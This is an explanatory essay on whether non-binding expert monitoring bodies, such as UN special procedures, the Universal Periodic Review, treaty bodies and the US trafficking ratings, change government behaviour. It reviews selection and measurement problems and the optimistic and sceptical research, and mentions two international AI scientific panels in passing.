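# Do non-binding expert monitoring bodies change state behaviour, and what follows for AI panels

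## What these bodies do, and why their effect is hard to measure

A monitoring body gathers and publishes findings on how governments behave, or on a risk they face, but cannot impose penalties. The United Nations has dozens of them in human rights alone. Their members write to governments, visit prisons and question ministers in public. Their advice is non-binding, which means that no state has a legal duty to follow it.

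Scholars have long disagreed about whether any of this changes what governments do. A court can order a prisoner's release, but a body that can only publish its findings needs somebody else to act on them, such as another government, a judge, a newspaper, or perhaps a ministry official who already wanted the change. Schmidt (2025), in *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability*, sorts the research into two camps. One holds that publicity discourages abuse and spreads better practice, while the other holds that it has no effect or makes governments more resistant to change.

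The debate now extends beyond human rights because governments have set up two expert panels on artificial intelligence that also have no power to compel anyone. But most of the statistical evidence still comes from the UN's human rights bodies, and it is hard to understand without knowing something about how those bodies work.

### The human rights bodies

The UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 member states, appoints independent experts to report on a theme or a country. Some work alone as special rapporteurs or independent experts, and others work in working groups of five. The UN calls the whole system the special procedures. In 2024 it had 60 mandates, of which 46 covered a theme, such as torture or the right to education, and 14 covered a single country (UN Human Rights Council, *Activities of special rapporteurs, independent experts and working groups*, 2025). *A Practical Guide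 to the UN Special Procedures* (Nolan, Leibl and colleagues, 2025), written for activists, explains that the experts are unpaid and are not UN staff, so most have another job. It also says plainly that they have no enforcement power.

The experts can send a communication, which is a letter to a government (or sometimes a company) about an alleged violation. A victim, a relative or a campaign group first sends in information. One or more experts then write the letter, asking for an explanation or for action, and the UN human rights office passes it to the country's diplomatic mission in Geneva, which forwards it to the capital. The UN publishes the letter after 60 days, or after 48 hours if it concerns a law or a draft law. The experts sent 665 communications in 2024 and received substantive replies to a little under half.

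Each expert also makes official visits, usually no more than three a year, and only where the government invites them. At the end of a visit, the expert gives a public statement of first findings, and later presents a full report to the Council. In 2024, experts made 57 visits to 44 states. Sixteen states had received requests for visits over the years and had never accepted one. Each expert also writes an annual report to the Council, and most report to the General Assembly as well.

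Two of the working groups handle individual cases more formally. The group on arbitrary detention hears from the detainee's side and the state, then adopts an opinion on whether the detention is lawful under international standards. It asks the government to report within six months on what it has done. It adopted 71 opinions in 2024, none of them legally binding. The group on enforced disappearances passes families' cases to governments and keeps each case open until somebody establishes what happened to the missing person. In 2024 it sent governments 1,198 new cases and clarified 212 cases.

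In the Universal Periodic Review (UPR), governments examine one another. Every UN member is reviewed about every four and a half years, and the fourth cycle began in November 2022, according to *UPR good practices 2022* (2023). The founding rules, in the UN Human Rights Council's *Report to the General Assembly on the Fifth Session of the Council* (2007), provide for three documents to inform each review. The government writes a report on itself. The UN human rights office compiles existing findings by UN experts and committees, and summarises submissions from campaign groups, national human rights institutions and others in a separate document. Each of the office's two documents is limited to ten pages.

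The state then sends a delegation to Geneva for a public dialogue. The session originally ran for three hours, but the UN Human Rights Council's *Follow-up to the Human Rights Council resolution 16/21* (2011) lengthened it to three and a half, with up to 70 minutes for the state under review. Other governments use the rest to ask questions and make recommendations. Schmidt counts 57,966 recommendations over the 387 reviews of the first two cycles, or about 150 per review. The state answers each one in writing. UPR Info, a group that follows the process, explains in its guide *States under review* that the state may accept or "note" a recommendation but may not reject it. In practice, noting a recommendation is a polite way of refusing it, though it stays in the published report. The next review is supposed to look at what became of the accepted recommendations. Governments may also file a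 progress report halfway between reviews.

The UPR has no effective way to deal with a state that stays away. The founding rules provide only that the Council will "address, as appropriate," cases of persistent non-cooperation. Israel missed its review in 2013 but attended a rescheduled session nine months later. The United States skipped its review in November 2025 and again on the rescheduled date, 10 November 2026. It is the first state to ignore the process fully, according to *US skipping mandatory review requires immediate response from UN Human Rights Council* (2026), a statement from ISHR, the Geneva campaign group that also published the guide for activists. The Associated Press reported that a review cannot go ahead without the state concerned (ABC News, 2026), so the Council postponed the American review again, to January 2027 (Xinhua, *U.S. skips UN human rights review for second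 time*, 2026).

Treaty bodies are committees of independent experts, one for each of the main UN human rights treaties, plus a subcommittee that inspects places of detention to prevent torture. Each committee examines only the states that have ratified its treaty. According to the United Nations' *The Human Rights Treaty Bodies* (2015), a state submits a report every four or five years, its officials spend about a day answering the committee's questions in public, and a few days later the committee publishes "concluding observations" with recommendations and a date for reporting back. Most committees also take petitions from individuals who have first tried every remedy at home, provided their state has ratified the treaty and separately agreed to the complaints procedure. The treaty binds the state, but the usual legal view is that the committee's findings carry authority without being binding.

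Scientific assessment panels, by contrast, gather experts to summarise the evidence for governments, usually without judging any one government. The best known is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its authors review the published research, and its member governments then approve the summary line by line. Both AI panels are of this kind: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025, and the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the 2023 summit at Bletchley in Britain.

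### Four levels of effect

People who say that monitoring "works" can mean very different things, so it helps to sort claimed effects into four levels.

1. A reply or promise. A government answers a letter from a special rapporteur, or accepts a recommendation at its UPR.
2. A law or policy. In January 2025 a group of UN experts called on Thailand to repeal its lèse-majesté laws, which punish criticism of the monarchy. Repeal would be a change at this level. (The call itself is not one.)
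3. Official conduct. Police, prosecutors or jailers act differently. The working group on arbitrary detention heard in 2024 that at least 50 people named in its opinions had gone free.
4. Harm to people. Fewer people in the country suffer torture, killing or disappearance.

A change on one rung does not always come with a change on the others. A government can accept a hundred recommendations and carry out none of them, or free one well-known prisoner while the prisons fill up. Schmidt finds that governments under review release more political prisoners and prosecute more officials, but finds no change in torture or political killing. Review therefore looks like a success if judged only by conduct and a failure if judged only by harm. A reasonable explanation is that a president can sign a pardon in an afternoon, whereas beatings in police stations often come from badly trained or badly supervised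 officers whom the president does not control from day to day.

### The selection problem

Nolan and colleagues describe the case of Rozina Islam, a Bangladeshi journalist who was detained in 2021 and charged under the Official Secrets Act after she reported on alleged mismanagement during the pandemic. UN experts wrote letters and made public statements on her behalf in 2023 and 2024. A court acquitted her in August 2024, the same month that mass protests drove out the government that had brought the case. The guide attributes the acquittal to domestic advocacy and UN pressure, which may be right, but the sequence of events doesn't show whether the letters mattered a great deal or not at all. The 50 releases on the ladder are hard to interpret for the same reason, because nobody knows how many of those people would have gone free anyway.

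The natural alternative to studying single cases is to compare many states, some criticised and some not, but this has a worse difficulty, called the selection problem. Monitors criticise governments that are behaving badly or look as if they are about to, and such governments were already more likely to get worse.

An invented example shows how much damage it can do. Suppose 50 of 200 states attract criticism, and 30 of those 50 would have become more repressive without it. Suppose also that the criticism stops 6 of the 30 from doing so.

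| | States | Would worsen with no criticism | Actually worsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticised | 50 | 30 (60%) | 24 (48%) |
| Not criticised | 150 | 15 (10%) | 15 (10%) |

A researcher sees only the last column. In it, 48% of the criticised states got worse and only 10% of the others did, so criticism seems to do terrible harm. In fact it helped. The gap of 38 percentage points is the sum of a true effect and a difference that was there beforehand:

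$$\underbrace{48-10}_{\text{what the researcher sees}}=\underbrace{(48-60)}_{\text{effect of criticism}}+\underbrace{(60-10)}_{\text{prior difference}}$$

Criticism lowered the risk by 12 points, and the prior difference of 50 points buried it.

Researchers can narrow the prior difference by comparing states of similar wealth, democracy and past repression, but this removes only the part they can measure. It does not account for a crackdown that a government is planning and local activists have heard about, which may well be what prompted the criticism. The bias can also favour the monitors. Experts visit only where a government lets them in, and a government that opens its prisons to a UN expert may already have decided to improve them. A simple comparison of visited and unvisited states would then credit the visit with a reform that was coming anyway. Treaties raise the same problem, because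 states choose whether to ratify them.

### Two research designs that deal with selection

One way around this problem is to use a natural experiment, in which something like chance decides which states come under scrutiny. If a lottery picks the states, those picked and those not picked should be alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured. Any later difference between them is then the effect of being picked, apart from chance variation. The UPR is a rare example, because the Council set the order of reviews largely by lottery.

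Usually there is no lottery, but an instrumental variable can take its place. This is an outside factor that changes the amount of criticism and has no other path to the outcome. Suppose that a campaign group's reports get less attention in years when wars and disasters elsewhere fill the news, so that 20% of states are publicly criticised in those years and 30% in quiet years. Suppose also that 20.1% of all states get worse in the busy years and 18.9% in the quiet ones. An extra 10 percentage points of criticism went with 1.2 points less worsening, so criticism reduces a criticised state's chance of getting worse by an estimated 1.2 divided by 0.10, or 12 points. That matches the invented example above, and the method doesn't require comparing criticised states with uncriticised ones.

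The method's estimate rests on a difference of two or three states in 200, which could easily be due to chance. It also covers only states whose treatment depended on the news, so it leaves out the notorious abusers that are criticised every year. The hardest assumption to check is that crowded news affects repression only through its effect on criticism. If governments save their crackdowns for times when the world is looking elsewhere, crowded news years would bring more repression even if criticism had no effect, and the estimate would be wrong.

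### When better monitoring looks like worse conduct

Both designs depend on knowing whether repression rose or fell. Most studies use scales that researchers build by reading annual reports, chiefly those of the US State Department and Amnesty International, and scoring each country. On these scales, governments worldwide were about as repressive in 2010 as in the late 1970s.

*Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* (Fariss 2014) argues that the flat line is an illusion, because over those decades the people writing the reports looked harder for abuse, looked in more places for it, and counted more acts as abuse. Fariss calls this the changing standard of accountability. The State Department's reports on Guatemala illustrate the problem. The section on torture ran to 329 words in 1981, 562 in 1991 and 3,669 in 2001. One widely used scale codes torture in those three years as "frequent",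 then "some", then "frequent" again. Torture may have become more common again after 1991, or the people writing the 2001 report may have known more and expected more. Courts have moved in the same direction. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights held, in *Selmouni v. France*, that acts it had once classed as only inhuman and degrading might in future count as torture.

To separate the two explanations, Fariss treated a country's true respect for rights as a hidden quantity, $\theta$, that thirteen different data series reflect imperfectly. Eight of them come from the annual reports. The other five record extreme events such as genocide and political executions, and the scholars who keep them go back and revise them as new evidence turns up. For the series based on reports, the chance that country $i$ in year $t$ gets score $k$ on scale $j$ is

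$$P(y_{itj}=k)=F(\alpha_{tjk}-\theta_{it}\beta_j)-F(\alpha_{tj,k-1}-\theta_{it}\beta_j)$$

where $F$ is an S-shaped (logistic) curve, $\beta_j$ is how closely the scale tracks the truth, and the $\alpha$ terms are the thresholds between one score and the next. The important part is the small $t$ on $\alpha$. It lets the thresholds drift from year to year, so that the same conduct can earn a harsher score in 2005 than in 1985. For the five event series Fariss held the thresholds still, and they anchor everything else.

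In a model with fixed thresholds, average respect for rights hardly changes, whereas in a model with drifting thresholds it worsens until the late 1970s and then improves steadily. The model with drifting thresholds also fits the data better, by 1,321 points on a standard measure where a difference of 5 or 10 is already substantial. The scores for political imprisonment also support this model. They show no drift, and Amnesty set out to document political prisoners from the start, so its standard there had less room to change.

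The corrected scores cover 1949 to 2010, and they overturn at least one well-known result. Earlier studies had found that states which ratified the UN Convention Against Torture abused people more than states which did not. On the corrected scores ratifiers do better, a finding that *The Changing Standard of Accountability and the Positive Relationship between Human Rights* (2017) takes up at length. (Selection still applies, so this is no proof that ratifying helps.)

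The correction depends on the five event series that anchor it, which record large-scale killing but little about beatings in custody. If governments stopped committing massacres but kept torturing, the model would tend to treat the steady torture scores as a sign of a tightening standard and show an improvement. David Cingranelli, who helped build one of the report-based scales, and Mikhail Filippov have disputed both the improvement and the shifting standard. Fariss answered that they offered little evidence on either point. The case that standards tightened seems strong, though it is less certain how much conduct improved.

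Comparing states within the same year largely removes the effect of a worldwide drift in standards. Local changes in reporting are harder to correct for. When a UN expert visits a country or its turn comes at the UPR, activists there collect testimony, journalists take an interest, and the next year's reports are longer. Recorded abuse can then rise in the states under scrutiny while actual abuse stays the same or falls. In the data this looks just like backlash. Choosing states for review by lottery does not solve the problem, because the states chosen also receive the extra attention.

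Governments can push the error the other way by hiding things. People who know they are being watched change what they do, which sociologists call reactivity, and the change is part reform and part concealment. Fariss cites the Philippines, where the authorities began making opponents disappear to avoid publicity over other abuses. Schmidt finds that states under review set up fewer truth commissions, which he interprets as a way of keeping old evidence hidden. He avoids part of the measurement problem by counting things that leave a public record, such as trials and amnesties, but these are also the things a government can most easily produce for an audience.

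## The case that scrutiny moves governments without sanctions

People who think reports can work without penalties give several reasons why a government might act on one it could ignore. The report may reach voters, judges and campaigners who can punish the government, or foreign governments with leverage over it. It may show willing officials how to fix a problem. Ministers may also dislike looking bad in front of their peers. All of these can contribute to one reform, but each depends on a different sequence of events and tends to fail at a different step.

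### Voters, courts and campaigners at home

In December 2014 the government of Azerbaijan arrested Khadija Ismayilova, a journalist who had investigated corruption around the president's family. *Can Shaming Promote Human Rights?* (Kinzelbach and Lehmann, 2015) recounts that she had expected the arrest and had written a letter to foreign diplomats who might want to help her. She answered "Thank you, but no" to those who could offer only private diplomacy. She wanted them to speak loudly, because people in Azerbaijan needed to know that they had support abroad.

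The political scientists Xinyuan Dai, in a 2007 book, and Beth Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), built theories around that domestic audience. Suppose a UN committee publishes a finding that police in some country beat suspects. Local lawyers already knew this, but now they have a document from outside the country's politics to cite in court. A newspaper prints it, and an opposition member asks the minister about it in parliament. If the minister expects to lose votes or a lawsuit, he has more reason to change the rules for interrogations than to defend them. Sometimes the minister changes them early to avoid a public dispute.

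When a finding fails to change what a government does, the usual reason is that its readers have no way to hurt the government. Simmons's results fit this. As Sikkink summarises them in a chapter of Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito's *Transnational Advocacy Networks* (2018), fully authoritarian governments often ratify human rights treaties for show, while in countries moving towards democracy many of the treaties improve human rights in practice. In a settled democracy, people have the means to press their government but often have less reason to. An obvious objection is that a country moving towards democracy would probably treat prisoners better even without a treaty.

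*Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (Simmons and Creamer 2019) examines the Convention against Torture, whose members report on themselves to a committee of experts. Self-reporting seems a weak form of monitoring, but the process may still influence governments because ministries have to gather records, campaign groups send the committee their own accounts, and the review repeats every few years. The study was the first to test systematically whether self-reporting under a treaty changes human rights outcomes. It followed states through successive reviews and linked repeated review to less torture. Simmons and Creamer also studied women's rights and found that self-reporting led to better domestic policy, according to *Assessing International Progress on Women's Rights*, a short account of that work.

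Selection is a serious concern here. *Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015), an earlier study by the same researchers, examined which members of the torture convention submit their reports. Reporting depended heavily on a government's commitment to human rights and its administrative capacity, so a state that reports regularly may already have been trying to stop torture. Comparing a state with its own past controls for its fixed characteristics, but a government whose commitment grows each year would produce the same pattern as an effective review.

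The 2015 study also found that states tend to report when their neighbours do. Neighbours' reporting is close to a valid instrumental variable for a state's own reporting, because it has no direct effect on how that state's police treat detainees. But neighbours also copy each other's policing, and democracy and war spread across borders, so neighbours' reporting could be related to the treatment of detainees in other ways.

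Schmidt's results on the UPR are another reason for caution. A lottery largely set the order of UPR reviews, and torture did not change. Both findings could be right, since the torture committee spends its whole session on one subject, while a UPR delegation receives recommendations on all areas of human rights. But the UPR finding comes from a stronger research design.

### Pressure by way of foreign capitals

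Local groups that cannot put pressure on their own government may find somebody abroad who can. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink called this the boomerang in *Activists beyond Borders* (1998). E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* describes how a government blocks local activists, who then ask international campaign groups for help. Those groups rally foreign governments or international institutions, which press the government responsible. A monitoring body can help in the middle of this sequence, because a foreign ministry has trouble checking a story from a distant prison but can quote a UN report.

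Sikkink, Thomas Risse and Stephen Ropp later described what they expect to happen once the pressure arrives. In their "spiral model", as Kinzelbach and Lehmann explain it, the government at first denies the abuse or represses harder. It then makes concessions that it does not mean. If pressure continues from inside and outside the country, it gets drawn into arguing with its critics on their terms, and in the end its officials take the norm for granted. Optimists of this school therefore expect a good deal of hypocrisy early on and do not count it as failure. (This makes the model hard to refute, because an empty promise and the first step of a real reform look identical for years.)

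The foreign government cannot be relied on to apply pressure, because it has other interests. Kim (2026), in *International and Domestic Determinants of Interstate Human Rights Shaming*, notes that existing research shows governments are more lenient towards states they are aligned with, but argues that principle and domestic politics also matter. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2017) describes campaigns that international groups start themselves after meeting an obstacle in international policy, bringing in local activists only later. The target government will find it easier to dismiss such a campaign as foreign meddling.

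Murdie and Davis (2012), in *Shaming and Blaming*, tested whether the combination of pressures matters. Their dataset covered public criticism of governments by more than 400 human rights organisations, drawn from Reuters reports and coded by who did what to whom. One entry is Human Rights Watch making a demand of the Macedonian government on 1 November 2001. In a summary for OpenGlobalRights, they give the sample as roughly 130 states between 1992 and 2004, or about 1,300 country-years (one country in one year). The outcome they measured was how far governments respected people's physical safety, meaning freedom from torture, killing, disappearance and political imprisonment.

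Their claim is about combinations, and a simplified formula makes it easier to see:

$$\text{effect of shaming}=\beta_0+\beta_1 D+\beta_2 T$$

Here $D$ is the presence of human rights organisations inside the country and $T$ is pressure from third parties, such as other governments, international organisations and individuals abroad. Murdie and Davis found no improvement from shaming alone, so $\beta_0$ is about zero. Shaming was associated with improvement where either $D$ or $T$ was high, and more so where both were. Third-party pressure mattered most, and where it was strong, improvement was likely even in countries with no domestic organisations.

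The third parties, however, choose when to join in. A foreign government may keep quiet about a useful dictator and criticise him only once his regime is weakening. Outside pressure and improvement would then coincide even if the pressure had no effect. Domestic organisations raise the same difficulty, since they multiply where a government has begun to tolerate them. Comparing country-years cannot fully rule out this explanation. The study does establish fairly well that criticism from campaign groups acting alone is a poor predictor of better conduct.

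### Abuses that never happen

*Shaming campaigns as a human rights tool*, an article on OpenGlobalRights, offers an optimistic reply to that null result, arguing that most of the benefit comes before anybody is shamed. In 1994 the Zapatistas, a small guerrilla group demanding political inclusion for indigenous people, took up arms in Mexico, and the army soon surrounded them. The government had a long record of crushing dissent, and many people expected a massacre. It negotiated instead, according to the article, because journalists and activists around the world were watching. A dataset of shaming would record little shaming and little abuse in this case, so a researcher might conclude that scrutiny had been unnecessary.

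The study behind the article therefore measures monitoring, meaning how much human rights information a country produces and the strength of the network producing it. It covers the world from 1976 to 2017. In many countries monitoring cut the chance of new abuses by 30%, and torture was about 60% less common at the 95th percentile of monitoring than at the 5th. Shaming had no effect, because by the time critics speak up, the government has already taken their criticism into account.

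If the threat of exposure deters abuse, then a comparison of shamed and unshamed states places the states where the threat worked best in the unshamed group. Selection would therefore bias the sceptics' comparison against finding an effect. But the deterrence argument has a selection problem of its own, because dense networks of journalists and activists grow in countries where their work is fairly safe. However, closer watching should uncover more torture, which makes a recorded fall of 60% more striking.

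Fariss set out to correct that last difficulty, which Sikkink calls the information paradox because scholars end up using activists' own documents to show that activism fails. In her example, the last years of Brazil's military government, which ended in 1985, score better on the two most popular scales of repression than the democratic period since, a verdict that almost no expert on Brazil would accept. Amnesty International and the US State Department had few sources there in the late 1970s, whereas today hundreds of groups can publish what they find. The scoring rules add to the problem. On one of the scales, a fall in killings by the state does not improve the score until there are fewer than fifty a year, so a drop from 200 to 80 does not change it.

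### Governments that lack the means to comply

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states generally tend to keep their agreements, whereas the discussion so far has treated governments as unwilling. They give three reasons. Officials have little time, so they follow the existing rule rather than repeatedly recalculate a treaty's costs and benefits. Governments spend years negotiating a treaty and are unlikely to sign one that ignores their interests. Officials also mostly feel obliged to obey the law. Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove this general tendency, or the opposing claim that states break their agreements whenever doing so benefits them. But they cite a search of two hundred years of American foreign relations by the political scientist Robert Keohane, who found only forty interesting cases where it was seriously in question whether an inconvenient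 commitment would be kept.

If deliberate cheating is rare, most failures need another explanation, and Chayes and Chayes suggest three. Treaty language can be vague enough for honest people to disagree about it, large social and economic changes take time, and a government may be unable to do what it promised. Any state can refrain from testing nuclear bombs in the atmosphere, but cutting sulphur dioxide by 30% depends on power stations and car drivers, so a state that promises it needs a law, detailed regulations and people to enforce them.

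When officials want to comply but the state is falling short, a monitoring body examines its record, finds out why, and recommends a clearer rule or better training. The officials take the advice, and conduct improves without pressure. This can also apply to torture. Where badly supervised officers do the beating, a ban on torture is much more like a promise to cut sulphur emissions, which requires a government to change what others do, than like the nuclear test ban, which only requires it to refrain from testing.

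A committee can identify a problem that it has no means to fix. It can point out, for example, that a country has no independent doctors to examine detainees, but it cannot pay for any. The theory also depends on good faith, and Chayes and Chayes concede that human rights may be an exception, because a state may sign such a treaty to please a domestic or foreign audience with little intention of carrying it out. They were also writing about binding treaties, which states feel some obligation to follow. A treaty body benefits from some of that sense of obligation, but a special rapporteur whose mandate rests on no treaty benefits less.

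High compliance is also weak evidence that monitoring has any effect, because governments mostly sign agreements they expect to be able to keep. *On Compliance* describes in a footnote how members of the whaling convention kept fully to the quotas its commission set, yet the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

### Ratings and reputation

The most detailed evidence for this view comes from research on human trafficking. Since 2001 the US State Department has published a yearly report that grades other countries' efforts to combat trafficking. Tier 1 is the best grade and Tier 3 the worst, and in 2004 the department added a "watch list" just above Tier 3. Kelley and Simmons, in *Politics by Number* (2015), asked whether countries in the report were quicker to make trafficking a crime. They counted a country only if it banned both sex and labour trafficking of men, women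 and children, with minimum sentences of three to five years. Fewer than 10% of states had criminalised trafficking when the reports began, and about 70% had done so a decade or so later.

The estimates come from a Cox model, a standard method for studying how long it takes until something happens. It estimates how much a factor multiplies the chance that a country will pass its law in a given year, if it has not already done so. For countries in the report, the multiplier was between 3.6 and 3.9. Suppose a country outside the report has a 5% chance each year. With a multiplier of 3.6, a country in the report would have an 18% chance each year, and its chance of having a law after five years would be about 63% instead of 23%.

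The grade mattered as well:

| Grade | Yearly chance of criminalising, compared with countries not in the report |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 2.6 to 3.4 times |
| Tier 2 | 1.7 to 1.9 times |
| Watch list | 4.6 to 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 | 7.2 to 8.2 times |

The figure for Tier 2 is statistically uncertain, but the jump from Tier 2 to the watch list is clear. Kelley and Simmons attribute it to a sharp distinction between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. They suggest that even Tier 1 countries acted to keep their good grade.

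In their account, a published grade embarrasses the minister or department responsible, who then finds out what the rater wants and tries to deliver it before the next edition. Pakistan's interior ministry behaved much like this when the country came off the watch list, issuing a press release that credited its minister and said Pakistan's stature in the world had risen. The reports also gave officials work to do. Before the reports began, most governments did not systematically collect or share information on trafficking, and the American embassies' yearly questions got foreign ministries, prosecutors, border police and campaign groups talking to each other.

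Kelley and Simmons checked whether the State Department had picked countries that were about to pass a law anyway, which would have made the multipliers meaningless. They found that it mostly picked countries with a bad trafficking problem and enough available information, and that aid, trade and wealth did not predict inclusion. Countries with poor grades tended to have worse civil liberties, which makes a new law less likely. But they were also more likely to have ratified the UN protocol on trafficking, which makes a new law more likely, so the models adjust for ratification. The main results held when Kelley and Simmons dropped the first four years of reports, all EU members, or every country that was always in Tier 1 or always in Tier 3.

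Some doubt remains, as they acknowledge. A government that records and shares its trafficking cases may already take trafficking seriously. The models adjust for gaps in a country's data, but seven of the ten kinds of data they use for this are unrelated to trafficking. In at least one case, Jordan, the department apparently lowered a grade to speed up a law that was already on its way.

The study is also not quite a test of scrutiny without sanctions. Since 2004 a bad grade has put American aid at risk, although waivers mean that countries have rarely lost any. Aid by itself made little difference, and countries in the report were more likely to pass new laws even if they received no aid, so fear of losing money is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the rater was the most powerful state in the world. The study also measured whether countries passed laws, the second of the four levels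 of effect, and does not show how many people escaped trafficking as a result.

This mechanism fails when the government does not care what the rater thinks. Kelley and Simmons remark that a competitiveness index from Switzerland carries more weight than the same index from Russia would. *Champions and Pariahs*, a survey experiment in the United States, supports an earlier step in the mechanism, that criticism can damage a country's reputation among onlookers. When one country criticised another over human rights, Americans thought worse of the target and better of the critic, though how much depended on US relations with the two countries. The experiment did not test whether the target's rulers care about such damage.

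### Repetition and domestic organisation

If the optimists are right, scrutiny should have more effect when it is repeated. A second report can list what the government promised after the first and failed to do. Campaigners learn the timetable and prepare for it, and officials can reuse the filing system they built for the last review. The effects should also take time to appear. In the trafficking study, a country's first fall to the watch list or below made no clear difference after one year, but by the third year it had doubled the yearly chance of a new law.

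Effects should also be larger where people are organised to use the findings, with independent newspapers, lawyers who can bring a case and elections that a government can lose. The optimists disagree about countries without such organisation. Simmons attributes most of the effect to it, so she expects a report to change very little in those countries. Murdie and Davis expect strong foreign pressure to make up for the lack of domestic organisation. Their disagreement matters most for closed authoritarian states that other governments are willing to press. If powerful allies shield such a state from foreign pressure, a report should change very little under either theory.

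## The case that criticism without consequences fails or backfires

Sceptics accept that states keep most of their agreements and often change their laws after a critical report, but they doubt that the scrutiny is the reason. Some also think that public criticism can leave people in the target country worse off.

### Promises that ask for little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), replied to Chayes and Chayes with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether a 75% cut in rehearsals has hurt the music in her district. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that kept its budget, and counts few mistakes in either. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, without considering that her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

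Governments choose which agreements to join, so Downs and colleagues ask how deep an agreement is, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose ten countries each emit 100 units of a pollutant a year, and newer factories will bring each of them down to 90 within five years whatever they sign. An agreement requiring each country to reach 90 in that time would have no depth, even if all ten complied.

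| Limit in the treaty | Countries that comply | Total emissions without the treaty | Total emissions with it | Pollution prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 10 of 10 | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| 60 | 4 of 10 | 900 | 780 | 120 |

The shallow treaty achieves nothing despite full compliance, while the deep one prevents 120 units of pollution even though it looks like a failure because most of its members break it. Real agreements can be very shallow. SALT II, the American-Soviet arms agreement of 1979, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. A monitoring body could also get full compliance by recommending only what governments already plan to do.

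Deeper agreements are harder to sustain because countries gain more by cheating on them. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them. Each would gain by keeping its own tariff up while the other cut, and the bigger the agreed cut, the more it would gain. In their example, the threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5%, but even a threat to retaliate for ever cannot sustain one of more than about 37%. A country that raises its tariffs hurts its neighbour's exporters, which gives the neighbour a reason to retaliate. Human rights agreements lack even this protection, because few governments lose much when another one tortures its own citizens.

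The history of oil tanker regulation suggests that exposure needs a penalty behind it. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the limit. In 1978 governments began requiring separate tanks for ballast water. Nearly every owner installed them, even though they were expensive and took up cargo space. Scholars who side with Chayes and Chayes treat this as a success for transparency, because an inspector can see a tank far more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost the owner about $20,000 a day. Violations became easier to detect and subject to this penalty at the same time, so it is hard to tell which change mattered more.

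Downs and colleagues concede that new technology, changing prices, political transitions and new ideas have done more for cooperation and compliance than dispute resolution and enforcement combined. But they complain that nobody knows much about how to bring about such changes deliberately.

### One abuse in place of another

A government may reform the practice it is criticised for and compensate with other abuses. Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) was the first worldwide statistical test of what follows publicity about human rights abuses, covering 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She counted Amnesty International's press releases and background reports on each country, articles in *Newsweek* and *The Economist* that used the words "human rights", and condemnations by the UN Commission on Human Rights. A combined index, from 0 to 3, records how many of the three sources (Amnesty,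 the magazines and the Commission) criticised a country in a given year.

She then looked at two outcomes a year later. The first was political terror, meaning killing, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment, which researchers score from 0 to 8 using the US State Department's reports. The second was abuse of political rights, such as rigged elections, which Freedom House, an American research group, rates from 0 to 6. Her models adjust for a country's recent record of abuse, democracy, wealth, population, war and treaty membership.

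| Source of publicity | Political terror a year later | Abuses of political rights a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesty | Higher | No change |
| *Newsweek* and *The Economist* | No clear change | No clear change |
| UN Commission | No clear change | No clear change |
| Combined index | No clear change overall, but more torture and disappearances | No clear change |

The increases were small. On the separate torture scale, which runs from 0 to 2, each additional source of publicity was associated with a score 0.047 higher. A country criticised by all three sources would therefore score about 0.14 higher the next year than a similar country criticised by none.

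The improvement in political rights is clearer in her other tests. Abuses of these rights were lower three years after publicity, and in a smaller sample of forty countries they fell within a year in the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania. In the Americas and Asia, terror rose at the same time. Terror did not clearly fall at any interval up to ten years after publicity. Neither democracies nor states that had ratified the relevant treaties did better than other countries after criticism, which weakens the optimists' case that relies on voters and courts.

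Hafner-Burton offers two explanations. One is that governments have limited control over abuses, because passing an electoral law is easier than stopping police, prison guards or armed groups from beating people. The other is that some rulers deliberately combine reform and terror. They hold the election that foreigners demand, then terrorise voters and opposition candidates to avoid losing it.

She finds both in Nigeria. Sani Abacha, the general who seized power in 1993, answered worldwide condemnation with a video and book called *Not in Our Character*. He held local elections while his forces frightened people away from the polls. Olusegun Obasanjo, who became president after Abacha's death, opened inquiries into past abuses and began to restructure the police, but within a few months fighting between ethnic and local groups had killed almost 1,000 people. (Those groups were mostly fighting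 each other, so the deaths are weak evidence about how governments respond to criticism.)

Selection is a worry here, and Hafner-Burton tried to address it with instrumental variables, including the number of a country's military personnel and how often it missed votes in the UN General Assembly. In the model of terror, these instruments predicted publicity poorly, and the estimate was far from statistically significant. Military size might also affect repression directly, which would make it an unsuitable instrument. She advises caution about the result.

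*Testing for Negative Spillovers* (Strezhnev, Kelley and Simmons 2020) sets out a further problem with the idea that governments swap abuses. The idea requires that reform leads to the new abuse, for instance that a government beats opposition voters because it has agreed to hold an election. But criticism might provoke the beatings directly, or activists might have raised the alarm because they saw a crackdown coming. Finding both reform and increased terror after criticism proves a swap only if criticism affects terror solely through political reform, which is as demanding as the assumption behind an instrumental variable. The paper relaxed that assumption, re-examined two prominent findings, and found weak evidence for a swap in both.

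Kelley and Simmons have argued elsewhere that monitoring works, so they are not neutral, but their logic is hard to fault. Downs and colleagues argue that states that keep their treaty promises might have behaved well without the treaty. By the same reasoning, states whose behaviour gets worse after criticism might have got worse anyway.

### Why defiance can pay

Criticism can also make the criticised policy more popular. In *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), the political scientist Rochelle Terman argues that the response depends on who is criticising. A government that ignores an ally risks losing trade, weapons or diplomatic support, and governments accept criticism from friends more often. A rival has little to withdraw, and people in the target country can easily believe that it only wants to harm them. Terman told UChicago News that leaders gain at home by standing up to foreign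 pressure and lose legitimacy by giving in. A leader who cared little about a policy may then have a reason to keep it or make it harsher.

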